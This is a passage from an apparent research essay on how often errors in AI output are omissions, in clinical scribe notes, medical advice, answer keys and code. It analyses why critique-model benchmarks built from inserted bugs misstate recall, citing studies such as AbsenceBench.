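Two clinicians on Anderson's team rated the potential harm of each error, and nine of the 13 most dangerous errors involved omissions. Two scribes left out the aspirin allergy of a pregnant patient whose baby was moving less. A note can still look good despite omissions. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* records omissions or deleted words for all six products it compares, yet rates the notes of three as excellent and the rest as good.

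People also leave things out when they write. In their paper on judges, Fox and colleagues used models to check 53 clinician-written notes against transcripts of the mock consultations. Missing facts accounted for 574 of the 1,030 discrepancies, or 56%. That count includes minor details, but anyone who condenses a fifteen-minute conversation into a page will also leave out some things that matter.

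The mix of errors also depends on what the scribe can perceive. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* describes a scribe that used video of simulated medication histories. The scribe got 46 of 2,160 data points wrong, and only ten of those errors (22%) were omissions. Most of the rest were details it recorded incorrectly, such as dates of birth and drug names.

### A census with a lower share

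The largest of these counts gives a much lower figure. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes and examined the resulting 565 notes. Some consultations were recordings of clinicians with actors, some were existing records of American outpatient visits, and the team wrote the other forty.

The counting had three stages:

1. A language model read every note twelve times. Eleven passes each looked for one kind of error, such as a wrong dose or a missing fact, and the last looked for anything else. Together they proposed 13,678 errors.
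2. The same model discarded the errors it rated unimportant, leaving 5,898.
3. Two models from different developers, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5, tried to refute each remaining candidate. Their instructions were to reject it if that was "at all defensible". A third model settled disagreements.

The panel upheld 618 findings, and 177 notes (31.3%) had at least one. Wrong output made up 33.5% of the findings, additions 29.3% and omissions 23.1%. The rest were misplaced text or did not fit any of the classes.

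Some of the omissions closely resemble the missing backup in the migration plan. One doctor told a patient that the symptoms suggested gastroenteritis, and the note recorded the resulting advice but not the diagnosis. Every sentence in the note could be correct, but a reader who hadn't heard the consultation would not know what the doctor had concluded. The panel upheld 53 findings of this kind, all from one product.

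A physician on the team upheld 20 of 21 findings that the panel had kept in a blind review, and an independent clinician upheld 12 of 12. They also judged all 13 candidates they saw that the panel had rejected to be real errors. The panel had rated these candidates as important, so they are not typical rejections, but they suggest that the panel was stricter than a practising clinician would be and that 31.3% is a low estimate.

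### How much the instrument matters

Fox and colleagues measured the effect of this strictness on 115 of the notes, which had 1,295 candidate errors. They had Claude Opus 5 review the candidates again under a lenient instruction to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected, even if it was minor. The model and the evidence were the same as before. They had also saved each model's separate verdicts under the strict instruction, so the same candidates can be counted in four ways.

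| Reviewer and instruction | Candidates upheld | Notes with a finding | Omissions among findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, strict | 9.3% | 27.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5.5, strict | 17.8% | 54.8% | 33.9% |
| Full panel, strict | 10.3% | 27.8% | 23.9% |
| Claude Opus 5, lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% | 28.2% |

The share of notes with a reportable finding ranges from 27.8% to 96.5%, so a scribe's error rate means very little unless we know which model reviewed the notes and what instruction it was given. The omission share varies much less. It rose by about six points when the instruction went from strict to lenient, a difference that could be chance, and changed by almost twelve points when a different model reviewed the notes.

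More lenient review alone would not raise the census's 23% to the 54% to 86% found in the human audits. Omissions were only 31% of the candidates in this sample, so a reviewer who upheld every candidate would have reported 31%. Much of the gap must therefore come from the notes themselves or from how people and models searched them. Only one of the eleven targeted passes looked for missing facts, whereas a rater with a list of required facts looks mostly for what is missing.

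The panel also upheld omissions less often than most other errors. Across the whole census, it upheld 6.1% of candidates from the omission pass and 24.6% of those from the fabricated-content pass. If it had upheld both at the higher rate, the omission pass would have yielded about 315 findings instead of 78, and omissions would have made up roughly 44% of the total. That is still below 54%, even though the correction is generous, since the panel also upheld most other kinds of candidates less often than fabrications.

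A model re-read forty of the omissions the panel had rejected and attributed 26 of the rejections to the fact being immaterial or not required in that kind of note. In ten cases the fact appeared elsewhere in the note. The panel counted these facts as present, but under some annotation schemes they would count as missing from the place where they belong. A doctor checking the allergy section before prescribing, for example, may not see an allergy mentioned three paragraphs later.

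The 618 findings correspond to perhaps 265 distinct errors, because several passes could report the same one, so it is safer to count notes. In the census, 15.4% of notes had a verified omission. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* reports a similar rate for real visits. In its pilot, 31 physicians used a scribe for two months, rated 356 of their own notes, and reported an accidental omission in 18% of them. The methods have little in common, so the agreement may be luck, but neither figure suggests that omissions are rare.

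### Do human auditors overlook omissions?

Biro and colleagues suspect that omissions are the hardest errors for clinicians to catch, because a clinician has to remember what the patient said to notice one, whereas a wrong statement appears on the page. If auditors have the same difficulty, the published omission shares are too low. For one product, the residents found 33 omissions and 28 other errors, an omission share of 54%. If they caught omissions half as often as other errors, the true ratio would be 66 to 28, and the share would be 70%.

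In the other 2025 study by Biro's group, physicians caught omissions in AI-drafted messages to patients about as often as objective errors, which is a reason not to make this correction automatically. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, 20 primary care physicians reviewed and edited 18 drafts, four of which contained a serious planted error. The errors were a misspelled drug name, outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, a failure to recognise signs of a possible blood clot, and advice that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a medical emergency, as a stomach bug. Each error was missed by at least 13 of the 20 physicians, and only one corrected all four.

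A test with four errors and twenty physicians is too small to show that omissions and objective errors are equally easy to find. Five of the physicians flagged the ketoacidosis message, which Medical Economics calls an omission, and the 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from about 11% to 47%. A twofold difference in detection rates between the two kinds of error could easily go unnoticed. The classification is also debatable. The message lacks a warning, but it also makes a wrong assessment by discussing stomach viruses when the child may have ketoacidosis. A physician could notice the problem by disagreeing with what the message says.

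The task also differs from an audit because these physicians were handling a queue of messages, most of which were fine, and 90% of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance. The auditors of clinical notes knew they were looking for errors, and some had a list to work from. Human auditors may undercount omissions in some settings, but that doesn't justify assuming they always do or raising an audit's omission share to compensate.

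### Medical advice

Unlike a scribe, a model that gives advice can omit a point that nobody raised but somebody should have, which is closer to the missing rollback plan. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested for such omissions with 100 cases based on real questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists. For each case, eight language models proposed good and bad courses of action, which the researchers merged into a list. Three physicians then rated every action from 1 (harmful) to 9 (essential). The final benchmark has 4,249 actions.

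This rating makes omissions and commissions comparable. A model makes a severe error if it leaves out an action that all three physicians rated 9 (an omission) or recommends one that all three rated 1 (a commission). Across 20 general models and four medical tools, the share of cases with a severe error ranged from 2.9% to 24.6%. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. An adviser that recommended nothing would have made a severe error in 37% of cases.

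Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the omission share may be too high, because the grading model often scored an action as omitted when the advice implied it without stating it. Many of the omissions also concerned counselling and follow-up, which a model might leave to the doctor, although the team did try prompts that asked for complete advice. The 80% therefore applies when the doctor follows the advice to the letter and treats it as complete. Still, most of the severe omissions would be hard to dismiss as pedantry, because the grader agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other, and an omission counted as severe only if three physicians had independently given the action the top rating.

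The method also biases the count of omissions downward, because the list of actions started from what eight language models had proposed. If all eight failed to propose an essential test, the physicians who did the rating probably never saw it, and no model could lose marks for leaving it out.

### Answer keys written by models

The most lopsided ratio comes from answer keys that models write for other systems to use. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, studied a production system with 43,227 scored items. When a key was wrong, it lacked an acceptable answer about ten times as often as it included an unacceptable one. For instance, the key to a vocabulary question might accept "glad" and "cheerful" for "happy" but not "joyful", so a student who wrote "joyful" would lose the mark.

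The 43,227 is the number of scored items, not errors. A model judged which answer keys were wrong, so Chen and colleagues label the result observational. A judge that is too generous to borderline answers may inflate the count of omissions by concluding that the key should have listed them. A judge that overlooks missing answers, as models did when the same team tested them as reviewers, may deflate it. Open-ended lists are also easy to leave incomplete, so the ten-to-one ratio may not apply to model output in general.

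Their experiments with code show how much the ratio depends on what one counts. Models wrote test suites for programming problems, and the suites accepted only 19% to 42% of the correct solutions. Viewed as a list of acceptable programs, such a suite omits most of the correct ones. But it rejected them because the models had invented requirements that weren't in the problem. A reader of the suite would find a test that shouldn't be there or a wrong expected value, and would call it a commission flaw.

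### Faults in software

Software engineers have long had a way to record whether a fault is an omission. *A Review On Software Defects Prediction Methods* (2020) describes orthogonal defect classification, which IBM introduced in 1992. It assigns each defect to one of several types intended not to overlap, such as algorithm, timing or interface. A separate label, the qualifier, records whether the code was missing, incorrect or extraneous. Engineers who apply the qualifier to every fault they fix in a project can calculate what share were omissions. They would have to interpret that share carefully, because localisable flaws such as missing null checks also count as missing code and could make up most of it.

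Fault records, like the detected bugs in the CriticGPT study, also start with somebody noticing a problem. *OpenCBS* (2022) recreates defects from forum posts about COBOL, an old language still used in business, and classifies them using the types and qualifiers. Its developers found it hardest to identify the defect in posts they couldn't reproduce, and tended to rate those posts as less relevant. That is a reasonable way to build a set of working examples, but it favours faults with a clear symptom, and people usually don't post about a missing backup until they need it.

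The clinical figures can't be used to estimate how common omissions are in code, because a scribe condenses a conversation that contains nearly everything the note needs, while a programmer, human or model, works from a request that leaves many requirements unstated. This could make omissions more common in code than in notes, or just harder to confirm.

### The range by domain

| Output | Omissions as a share of errors | Who or what counted |
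|---|---|---|
| Notes by commercial and free AI scribes | 54% to 83% | Residents and clinicians |
| Notes by ChatGPT-4 | 86% | Raters with a list of facts |
| Notes by three scribes in the 2026 census | 22% to 34% | Models, under four review standards |
| Medication histories by a scribe with video | 22% | Comparison with a human scribe's record |
| Notes by clinicians | 56% | Models comparing notes with transcripts |
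| Medical advice by models | Over 80% of severe errors | Physicians' ratings, applied by a model |
| Answer keys by models | About 91% | A model |
| Software | No comparable figure | Would require a missing-code label on each fault |

Omissions make up from about a fifth to more than four-fifths of the errors in clinical notes. The rows count different things, so averaging them would be a mistake. The low figure comes from the census, which had ten passes looking for other kinds of error and a panel that rejected most omissions. Even so, omissions were more than a fifth of the errors that remained. A test of a clinical reviewer that contained only added or altered statements would therefore leave out at least a fifth of the errors, and by most of these counts more than half.

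## What a score on inserted bugs leaves undetermined

A critique model's recall depends on the mix of flaws in the work it reviews. Suppose that a share w of the flaws in real use are omissions, and that the model finds a share R_o of the omissions and a share R_c of the commissions. Its overall recall is then

R = w·R_o + (1 − w)·R_c.

In a benchmark made up entirely of inserted bugs w is zero, so the benchmark measures R_c alone.

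In an invented example, a critique model has a recall of 0.85 on commissions (R_c) and 0.25 on omissions (R_o), and 60% of the flaws in use are omissions. Of every 100 flaws, it finds 34 of the 40 commissions and 15 of the 60 omissions. Its recall in use is therefore 0.49, although it scores 0.85 on the benchmark.

A tester who has used only inserted bugs doesn't know that R_o is 0.25. It could be anything from 0 to 1, so recall in use could lie anywhere from 0.34 to 0.94. The gap between these bounds always equals w. Testing another thousand inserted bugs would make the estimate of R_c more precise, but it wouldn't narrow the gap. With the omission share of 23% from the census of clinical notes, the bounds would be 0.65 and 0.88. With the 83% that Biro's group found for one AI scribe, they would be 0.14 and 0.97.

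Including a few omissions in the benchmark hardly helps if nobody scores them separately. Suppose a tenth of the planted flaws are omissions and the model finds 79% of all the flaws. It might have found none of the omissions and 88% of the errors of commission, or all of the omissions and 77% of the errors of commission. If omissions make up 60% of the flaws in actual use, the model could find anywhere from 35% to 91% of those flaws.

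These bounds are slightly optimistic, because they assume the model finds naturally occurring commissions as often as inserted ones. The formula also counts every flaw equally. A tester who cares more about dangerous flaws can weight each flaw by its severity, and w then becomes the omissions' share of the total harm.

### When the lower score belongs to the better critic

Testers often want to know only which of two critics is better, but a score on inserted bugs can also rank them wrongly. For example, critic A might find 90% of commissions and 20% of omissions, while critic B finds 80% of commissions and 50% of omissions.

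| Omission share in use | Recall of critic A | Recall of critic B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (as in the benchmark) | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 0.25 | 0.725 | 0.725 |
| 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.62 |

A leads by 10 points on commissions and trails by 30 on omissions, so the two tie when 10 × (1 − w) = 30 × w, which gives w = 0.25. Above that share B is better, although a company that relied on the benchmark would buy A. (B might also raise more false alarms, which recall doesn't show.)

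The ranking can reverse only if the critic that is worse on commissions is better on omissions. If stronger models tend to be better at both, a benchmark of inserted bugs will usually rank them correctly. That assumption seems plausible for models of very different ability. It is less safe for two versions of the same model, because training can change recall by very different amounts for different flaws. *INVAR-Agri* (2026) tested a model that looks for discrepancies in farm-machinery manuals, before and after further training. In one of two set-ups, its detection of weakened obligations fell from 94% to 30%, while detection of wrong units fell only from 100% to 88%. In the other set-up, its detection of wrong numbers rose from 26% to 85%. None of these flaws is clearly an omission, but the results show that an average score can obscure large differences between types of flaw.

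### Why recall on omissions may be much lower

We can't assume that R_o is close to R_c, because an omission, unlike a wrong line, can only be found by checking the work against a list of requirements. If nobody has written that list, writing it may be most of the work of the original task.

Chen and colleagues formally state a version of this argument for answer keys. They call omissions "witness-poor", where a witness is an item that proves the key wrong. One puzzle in their experiments asks for a number between 1 and 100 whose two digits differ by exactly 2. Fifteen numbers qualify. Suppose a key lists all of them except 20, and a reviewer who doesn't know the rule can ask an infallible judge whether any given number qualifies.

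If the key also contained a wrong number, the reviewer would find it in at most fifteen questions by asking about each number on the list. Finding the missing number is harder, because 86 numbers are not on the original list. A reviewer who asks about 85 of them and hears "no" every time still can't tell whether the last one belongs. The general proof works the same way, using two possible correct sets that agree about everything in the key but differ over one unlisted item. The judge's answers are identical for both sets unless the reviewer names that item.

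The argument holds only if the reviewer has fewer questions than there are unlisted candidates and has no independent evidence of how complete the key is. A reviewer who learns that fifteen numbers qualify has such evidence, and knows that one is missing, though not which. Plans and programs easily meet the first condition, since nobody can list every step that a plan might have included. Whether they meet the second depends on what the reviewer can compare them with.

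Even under these conditions, the proof shows only that a reviewer can't certify that nothing is missing. Chen and colleagues say that reviewers may still notice an omission. The proof applies equally to people and machines, so it can't explain why a language model would do worse than a physician. R_o may be close to R_c in some settings, as it seemed to be for the physicians who reviewed patient messages, but a tester has to measure R_o to find out.

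Review can also change the mix of flaws. In the invented example, the critique model finds 49 of 100 flaws. If the author fixes all of them, 45 of the remaining 51 (88%) are omissions. Chen and colleagues show that a reviewer who only strikes out wrong entries makes an answer key more precise but leaves every omission in place. In the production system they studied, wrong entries became rarer with each round of self-review, while missing ones became more common. That evidence is weak because the model that diagnosed the errors was unreliable, repeating only 25% of its "fail" verdicts when rerun on the same open-format questions.

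### Does finding an omission require redoing the work?

*From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) discusses the court rules that require New York lawyers to review documents drafted with AI. A lawyer can check a fabricated citation against a legal database, but Williams argues that for a missing precedent or fact, "the only way to find it is to redo the work", so reviewing the output can't fulfil the lawyer's duty "even in principle".

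Spelled out, the argument runs:

1. A missing item is not in the document.
2. Nothing in the document points to what is missing.
3. The reviewer must therefore learn about it from somewhere else.
4. The only other source is the work itself, done again.
5. So only redoing the work can reveal what is missing.

The first premise is true by definition. The second is often true, but some omissions can be detected from the document alone. For example, a brief may set out a three-part legal test and argue only two of the parts, or a migration plan may call for restoring the backup if the row counts differ, although no step creates one.

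The fourth premise, which Williams doesn't argue for separately, is the weak one. Auditors face the same problem when they check whether a company has recorded all its sales. PCAOB's *AS 2315*, a standard from the American audit regulator, partly supports Williams, since it says an auditor can't find omitted items by sampling the recorded ones. But it says to sample instead from a source that includes the omitted items. For example, the auditor can take shipping documents and check whether the accounts contain a sale for each. If 3 of 60 shipments have no matching sale, the auditor can estimate an omission rate of about 5% without redoing the bookkeeping.

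The missing backup in the migration plan is easier still, because the reviewer only has to compare four steps with the company's written rule. The rule took some effort to write, but it applies to every later plan. Similarly, to notice that a proof covers only even numbers, the reviewer needs to know that odd numbers exist but doesn't need to prove the theorem again.

Even a short rule helps only if the reviewer applies it. Chen and colleagues gave models fifteen words and a rule such as "contains a double letter". With reasoning off, GPT-5.1 had an F1 score of 0.93 (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect) when it judged the words one at a time, but only 0.67 when it had to list all the words that fit. With reasoning on, it scored 0.98 on both tasks. Much smaller models also scored at least 0.98 when they could write the rule as a short program and have it run. So a model with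 a compact rule can produce a nearly complete list if it can reason through the candidates or use a program to check them.

The results were less encouraging when there was no compact rule. Models had to write tests that accept every correct solution to a programming problem, given only a prose description and examples. Reasoning helped Claude Opus 4.8 considerably, but its tests were still less accurate than its judgements of individual solutions. Reasoning didn't help GPT-5.1. These models are no longer the strongest, so the size of the gap may be out of date. The numbers probably matter less than the distinction between applying a stated requirement and working out what the requirements are.

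Williams's claim is most plausible for tasks of the second kind. A lawyer who doesn't already know a controlling precedent has to search for it to find out that a brief has missed it, and the search may be most of the work. But she doesn't have to redraft the brief. Her search could also fail, since she may use the same search terms as the AI system and miss the same case. A more defensible claim is that a reviewer has to know, find or reconstruct what the work should contain, and that the effort ranges from reading one rule to redoing nearly the whole task.

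Williams comes close to this position elsewhere in the paper, writing that reviewing *some* outputs takes as much work as producing them. The paper's research agenda also includes finding ways to build reliable reference answers without redoing the task by hand every time, which would be impossible if premise 4 were strictly true.

Some models may redo the work even when they don't need to. In *AbsenceBench*, the model has both the original document and the shortened one, so it only needs to compare them. Yet reasoning models typically produced reasoning text several times as long as the document, and *AbsenceBench* suggests that they may have been trying to reconstruct the original.

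R_o depends partly on whether the critique model has a list to check against. Suppose half of the omissions that occur in use violate a written checklist. If a model with the checklist finds 90% of those and 10% of the rest, its R_o is 0.50. Without the checklist, it might be 0.10. When Fox and colleagues had models list the facts in a consultation before checking the note, the models detected more omissions than when they just looked for problems. A recall figure for omissions is therefore hard to interpret unless the tester says whether the model had a list and who made it.

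### If inserted bugs also supply the reward

Developers also train critique models on inserted bugs, as OpenAI did with CriticGPT. Reinforcement learning makes responses that receive a high reward more likely. If the reward depends only on finding inserted bugs, a critic can get the full reward by checking whether each line is right, without checking whether anything is missing. Training might then not improve the critic's recall on omissions, and might even lower it. This is an inference from how the reward works, not an experimental finding.

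A simple invented reward shows the reasoning. The critic gains 1 point for naming a flaw in the answer key and loses c points for any other complaint. If a complaint has a probability p of matching the key, it is worth

p − (1 − p)·c

points on average. When every planted flaw is an inserted bug, p is zero for "there is no backup". The complaint costs c points, even if the backup really is missing. If c is zero, the complaint costs nothing, but it doesn't earn anything either.

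*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) describes a real reward of this general type. A model reads a short Python function and either calls it correct or gives a counterexample, an input on which the function goes wrong. Each buggy function is a correct one changed in a single place, for example by swapping an operator or dropping a condition. The model earns 0.3 for answering "correct", whether or not the function has a bug, a separate reward for a valid counterexample, and nothing otherwise.

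A dropped condition is an omission, and this reward can teach a model to find it, because the researchers kept only changes that made the function fail a test. But a function that lacks a backup or a log entry may still return the right value every time. In that case no counterexample exists, so the model earns 0.3 for approving the function and nothing for objecting. That is reasonable for short programming exercises, which rarely need backups, but it would be a worse way to train a reviewer of database migrations.

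The inference applies less directly to CriticGPT, because its reward reflected contractors' overall ratings, and a contractor could give credit to a critique that named a missing safeguard. What it learned also carried over to other kinds of work. McAleese and colleagues ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called "flawless", most of which weren't code. When the critic reported a problem, contractors who saw its critique agreed 24% of the time that the answer had a problem serious enough to lower its rating substantially. Second raters who judged "flawless" answers without critiques gave similarly poor ratings 6% of the time. The team doesn't say how many of these problems were omissions, but the result gives reason to doubt that a critic learns only the exact flaws in its training set.

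Unrewarded behaviour doesn't necessarily disappear during training. Chen and colleagues trained a small model to supply a word with a given meaning, and rewarded it only for words in an answer key that lacked about half of the accepted synonyms. Correct words missing from the key made up 11% of the model's correct answers before training and 12% afterwards, although the researchers had predicted that it would stop giving them. The training was brief, with one pass through the data, and the model was writing answers instead of criticising them.

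Another experiment had less predictable results. Vosoughi, Kasturi and colleagues (2026), in *Unmentioned Checklist Findings Change How Reinforcement Learning Appears to Improve Chest Radiograph Report Checking*, trained a model to fill in a checklist of twelve findings from a chest X-ray. During training, a program marked any finding the model hadn't mentioned as absent, so the model lost nothing by leaving out a finding that was absent. The model listed 10.4 findings on average before training. Three separate training runs, which differed only in their random seed, changed that average to 7.6, 10.7 and 11.9. This model was also writing, not reviewing, but the spread suggests that when a reward doesn't penalize a kind of omission, the model's thoroughness after training may depend on chance.

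Skill with inserted flaws also may not always transfer to natural ones. *BugPilot* (2025) found that bugs other agents had made by accident while adding features were more efficient training material for software-repair agents than deliberately inserted bugs. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) tried to teach small models to recognise and correct inserted mistakes in multiplication and sudoku, but the training did not get them to correct their own. Neither experiment separates omissions from commissions or trains a critic for human supervisors, so this evidence is only indirect.

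A direct test would train two critics from the same starting model, one on inserted bugs only and the other on an equal mixture of inserted bugs and planted omissions. Both would need the same number of examples, the same share of clean work and the same penalty for false complaints. The researchers would then measure R_o, R_c and the false-alarm rate for both critics and the starting model, on new tasks that include naturally occurring omissions. They would have to repeat the training with several random seeds, because the three X-ray runs ended up so far apart.

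Parts of this design already exist. *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly* (2026) describes two small critics, one trained on errors a model made on its own and the other on synthetic errors. The proposed test would vary the type of flaw instead of its origin. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) creates training bugs by removing blocks of code, so deletion can supply many flaws. The researchers would also need omissions that break no test, such as the missing backup, because a critic could find many of the others by noticing that the program fails.

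If the critic trained on inserted bugs had a lower R_o than the untrained model at a similar false-alarm rate, the training would have made it worse at detecting omissions. If its R_o were unchanged while the other critic's rose, training on inserted bugs would be harmless but insufficient. If both critics improved on omissions by the same amount, the inference would be wrong, at least for that model and those tasks, and developers could keep training with inserted bugs alone.

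## Tests with removed lines and shortened answer keys

Recall on omissions is easiest to measure when it is clear what should be present. A poem has a fixed set of lines, and anyone can check whether a word contains a double letter. Two experiments used such material, so the testers could count missed omissions without asking an expert what the work needed.

### Removed lines, with the original alongside

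In *AbsenceBench*, a model gets a document and a copy from which a program has deleted about a tenth of the lines, and has to list the deleted lines. The 4,302 items are poems cut to between 100 and 1,000 lines, generated sequences of numbers, and code changes from popular GitHub repositories. The prompt gives a plausible reason for the task, such as a student practising a poetry recitation who may have skipped some lines. The model therefore knows to look for missing lines, and it has the complete original.

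A model could get perfect recall by copying out the whole original, so the main score is F1, pooled over all the documents of one kind:

F1 = 2·TP / (2·TP + FP + FN),

where TP is the number of deleted lines the model lists, FP the number of other lines it lists, and FN the number of deleted lines it leaves out.

The best of the 14 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning turned on, averaged 71.2%. Reasoning raised its score by 7.6 points and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's by only 2.7. Code was the hardest material, and no model scored above 40% on it.

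To check whether the omissions themselves caused the difficulty, the researchers ran a control with three of the models. They inserted lines about Harry Potter characters into the poems and code changes, about as often as they had deleted lines before, and asked the models to identify the extra lines. They also repeated the original test with a visible marker wherever a line was missing. The table gives the F1 scores in percent.

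| Model and material | Lines added | Lines removed | Lines removed, gaps marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, poems | 99.5 | 73.5 | 87.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, code | 97.1 | 35.7 | 64.9 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, poems | 99.5 | 30.2 | 50.4 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, code | 92.1 | 31.3 | 46.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, poems | 99.5 | 32.8 | 60.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, code | 86.2 | 29.0 | 46.8 |

On average, the models scored 56.9 points lower on removed lines than on added ones, but the control made the added lines easy to find. The prompt identified the added lines as related to Harry Potter. Finding a removed line requires comparing the text with the original, but a line about Hermione stands out in a Victorian poem or a code change without any comparison.

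A fairer control would show the model the same two documents in reverse order, with the shortened poem first and the full one second, and ask which lines the second adds. The correct answer would be the same as before. If models did well on this version, the direction of the change would matter, but if they did badly, much of the 56.9-point difference would be due to the Harry Potter text.

*AbsenceBench* also reports that models did worse when fewer lines were missing, at least for poems and numbers. The researchers suggest that scattered gaps interrupt a model more often than long ones while it reproduces the text. Part of the effect may come from how F1 is calculated. Suppose a model finds 90% of the deleted lines in a 200-line poem and wrongly lists 5% of the remaining lines. With 100 lines deleted its F1 is 0.92, and with 20 deleted it is 0.77, although its ability hasn't changed. The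 same calculation affects a critique model's score, since a plan under review may lack only one or two things.

### The attention hypothesis

*AbsenceBench* proposes that the cause is attention, the mechanism by which a transformer (the architecture behind most language models) draws on the text it has read. The model computes a vector called a key for every position in the text. When it processes a new position, it computes another vector, the query, and gives each position j it can look back to a weight proportional to

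exp(q·k_j / √d),

where q is the query, k_j the key at position j, and d the length of the vectors. The weights always add up to 1 over the positions that exist. A line missing from the copy has no position there and no key, so it can't receive any weight.

To test this idea, the researchers marked every gap with the words "missing line" in angle brackets. The three models' average scores rose by about 18 points, a relative gain of 41.9%. Marking the gaps with ten underscores instead gave a smaller relative gain, about 29%.

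The hypothesis predicts this gain, but so do many others. A marker gives the model something to attend to, but it also reveals where each gap is and how many lines are missing. That information would help a human proofreader too, so the gain doesn't by itself show that the model missed the gaps because its attention had no keys there. Putting a neutral marker after every line of the copy, whether or not the next line is missing, would separate the two effects by supplying extra positions without revealing the gaps.

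The deleted line also has a key, because the model is given both the original and the copy. The line has no counterpart in the copy, but inserted lines have no counterpart in the original, and models found those almost perfectly. Either the missing counterpart isn't the problem, or the models recognised the inserted lines by their subject without needing to compare the documents. The swapped version of the control would also help distinguish between these explanations.

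Even with the gaps marked, the models scored far lower than they did on added lines. Across the six rows of the table, marking the gaps recovered a little over a third of the difference. The models must have had trouble with something besides finding the gap, perhaps choosing exactly the right lines to list.

*Attention Overflow* (Sileo, 2025) offers a different explanation that also involves attention. The best models of mid-2024, when asked to suggest items missing from a list, started to repeat items already on it once the list reached about 100 entries. Avoiding a repeat requires attending to every entry at once, so on this account the problem is too many keys rather than a missing one. That would fit the poems in *AbsenceBench*, where longer texts clearly lowered the scores, but not the code changes, where length made little difference and the scores were lowest.

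Fox and colleagues write that the marker test confirmed the attention mechanism, and they use that mechanism to explain why judges miss omissions in clinical notes. *AbsenceBench* itself calls the idea only an "initial hypothesis" and asks for studies of what happens inside the models. But Fox and colleagues are right that a reviewer can't use markers in practice, because anyone who knew where to put them would already have found the omissions.

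### Scores for a later model

These results are for models from early 2025. The AbsenceBench website, *Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing*, still had the same models at the top of its leaderboard in June 2026. Benjelloun, Bianco and colleagues (2026) report a newer result in *Croissant Tasks*, a paper on a file format for specifying machine-learning evaluations. They tested whether a coding agent could rebuild published benchmarks, including *AbsenceBench*, which they ran on 3,278 items with Claude 4 Sonnet.

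With the original paper's prompts, the model scored 98.6% on poems and 100% on number sequences. On code it scored only 44.7%, compared with 40% for the best earlier model, even though its recall was 99.9% and it missed only about three of some 3,300 deleted lines. The score was low because its precision was 28.8%. It listed an average of 13.1 lines per code change when an average of 3.8 were missing.

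So this model hardly ever missed a deleted line, but on code it listed far too many lines that were still there. The earlier models may have had the same problem. A model gets an F1 of 40% if it finds every deleted line and adds three wrong ones for each, or if it finds a quarter of the deleted lines and adds no wrong ones. *AbsenceBench* doesn't report precision and recall separately, so its title, *Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing*, may not describe what went wrong on code.

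In the first full run for the new scores, the model stopped following its instructions on long prompts, and the pooled F1 was 71%. The team then split the run into smaller chunks, checked that each had the right number of answers in the right order, and repeated some of them, which raised the figure to 96%. The checks didn't test whether answers were correct, so they shouldn't have favoured correct ones. The score also depended on the prompt's wording. A more generic request for omissions lowered the score on code to 23.4%, and the model then listed 26 lines per change.

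Claude 4 Sonnet is now an old model, and its successors can presumably find deleted lines at least as well. For poems and numbers, the gap between detecting additions and detecting removals has practically closed. For code, the remaining problem is false alarms, which a better prompt might reduce. *AbsenceBench* points out that a simple program could do the task perfectly, so a model that can run code needn't rely on its attention.

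### Answer keys with entries added or deleted

A reviewer seldom has a complete original to compare with. Chen and colleagues removed it. In their main review experiment, a model sees a definition, an example sentence and a proposed answer key, which lists the single words that can have that meaning. The correct keys come from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning, and contain three to eight words. Each of 240 keys appears in three versions:

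- the correct key
- the key with two wrong but related words added, such as an antonym or a broader term
- the key with two valid words deleted

The reviewer has to name words to remove and words to add. It catches a wrong entry by naming it for removal and recovers a deleted one by naming it as an addition. Chen and colleagues used three sizes of Qwen2.5, an older family of open-weight models.

| Reviewer | Wrong entries caught | Deleted entries recovered | Removals per correct key | Additions per correct key |
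|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.6% | 10.0% | 2.06 | 1.10 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 86.0% | 14.8% | 1.83 | 1.18 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 86.0% | 37.5% | 1.09 | 5.46 |

The smallest model caught wrong entries seven times as often as it recovered deleted ones. It often added words, including about one to every key that needed none, but it rarely added the missing ones.

The last two columns weaken the comparison. The 7B model removed an average of two words from each correct key, which would be a quarter of the valid entries even if every key had eight words. A model that removes valid words this often will also remove many wrong ones by chance, so 70.6% overstates its skill.

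The largest model recovered more deleted words, but it also proposed more than five unsupported additions per correct key. If it made unsupported additions at the same rate on the shortened keys, only about one in eight of its additions was a word the researchers had deleted. Some of the "unsupported" additions may have been valid, because WordNet lacks some synonyms. A reviewer that proposes a valid word missing from WordNet is marked as raising a false alarm, as a critic of the migration plan would be for pointing out a missing rollback plan.

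### A stronger reviewer and a stricter count

Chen and colleagues then repeated the experiment with GPT-5.1 and added a second kind of key with no such gaps. For this key, the reviewer is given fifteen words and a mechanical rule, such as "contains a double letter", and the key lists the words that satisfy the rule. The reviewer can find a deleted entry by checking which of the fifteen words missing from the key satisfy the rule, without having to generate any new words.

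To allow for luck, the researchers subtracted the share of correct keys on which the reviewer made the same kind of edit.

| Key and planted error | Planted errors found | Correct keys with that kind of edit | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule, wrong entry added | 94% | 64% | +0.30 |
| Rule, valid entry deleted | 64% | 54% | +0.09 |
| Synonyms, wrong entry added | 86% | 65% | +0.20 |
| Synonyms, valid entry deleted | 57% | 84% | −0.27 |

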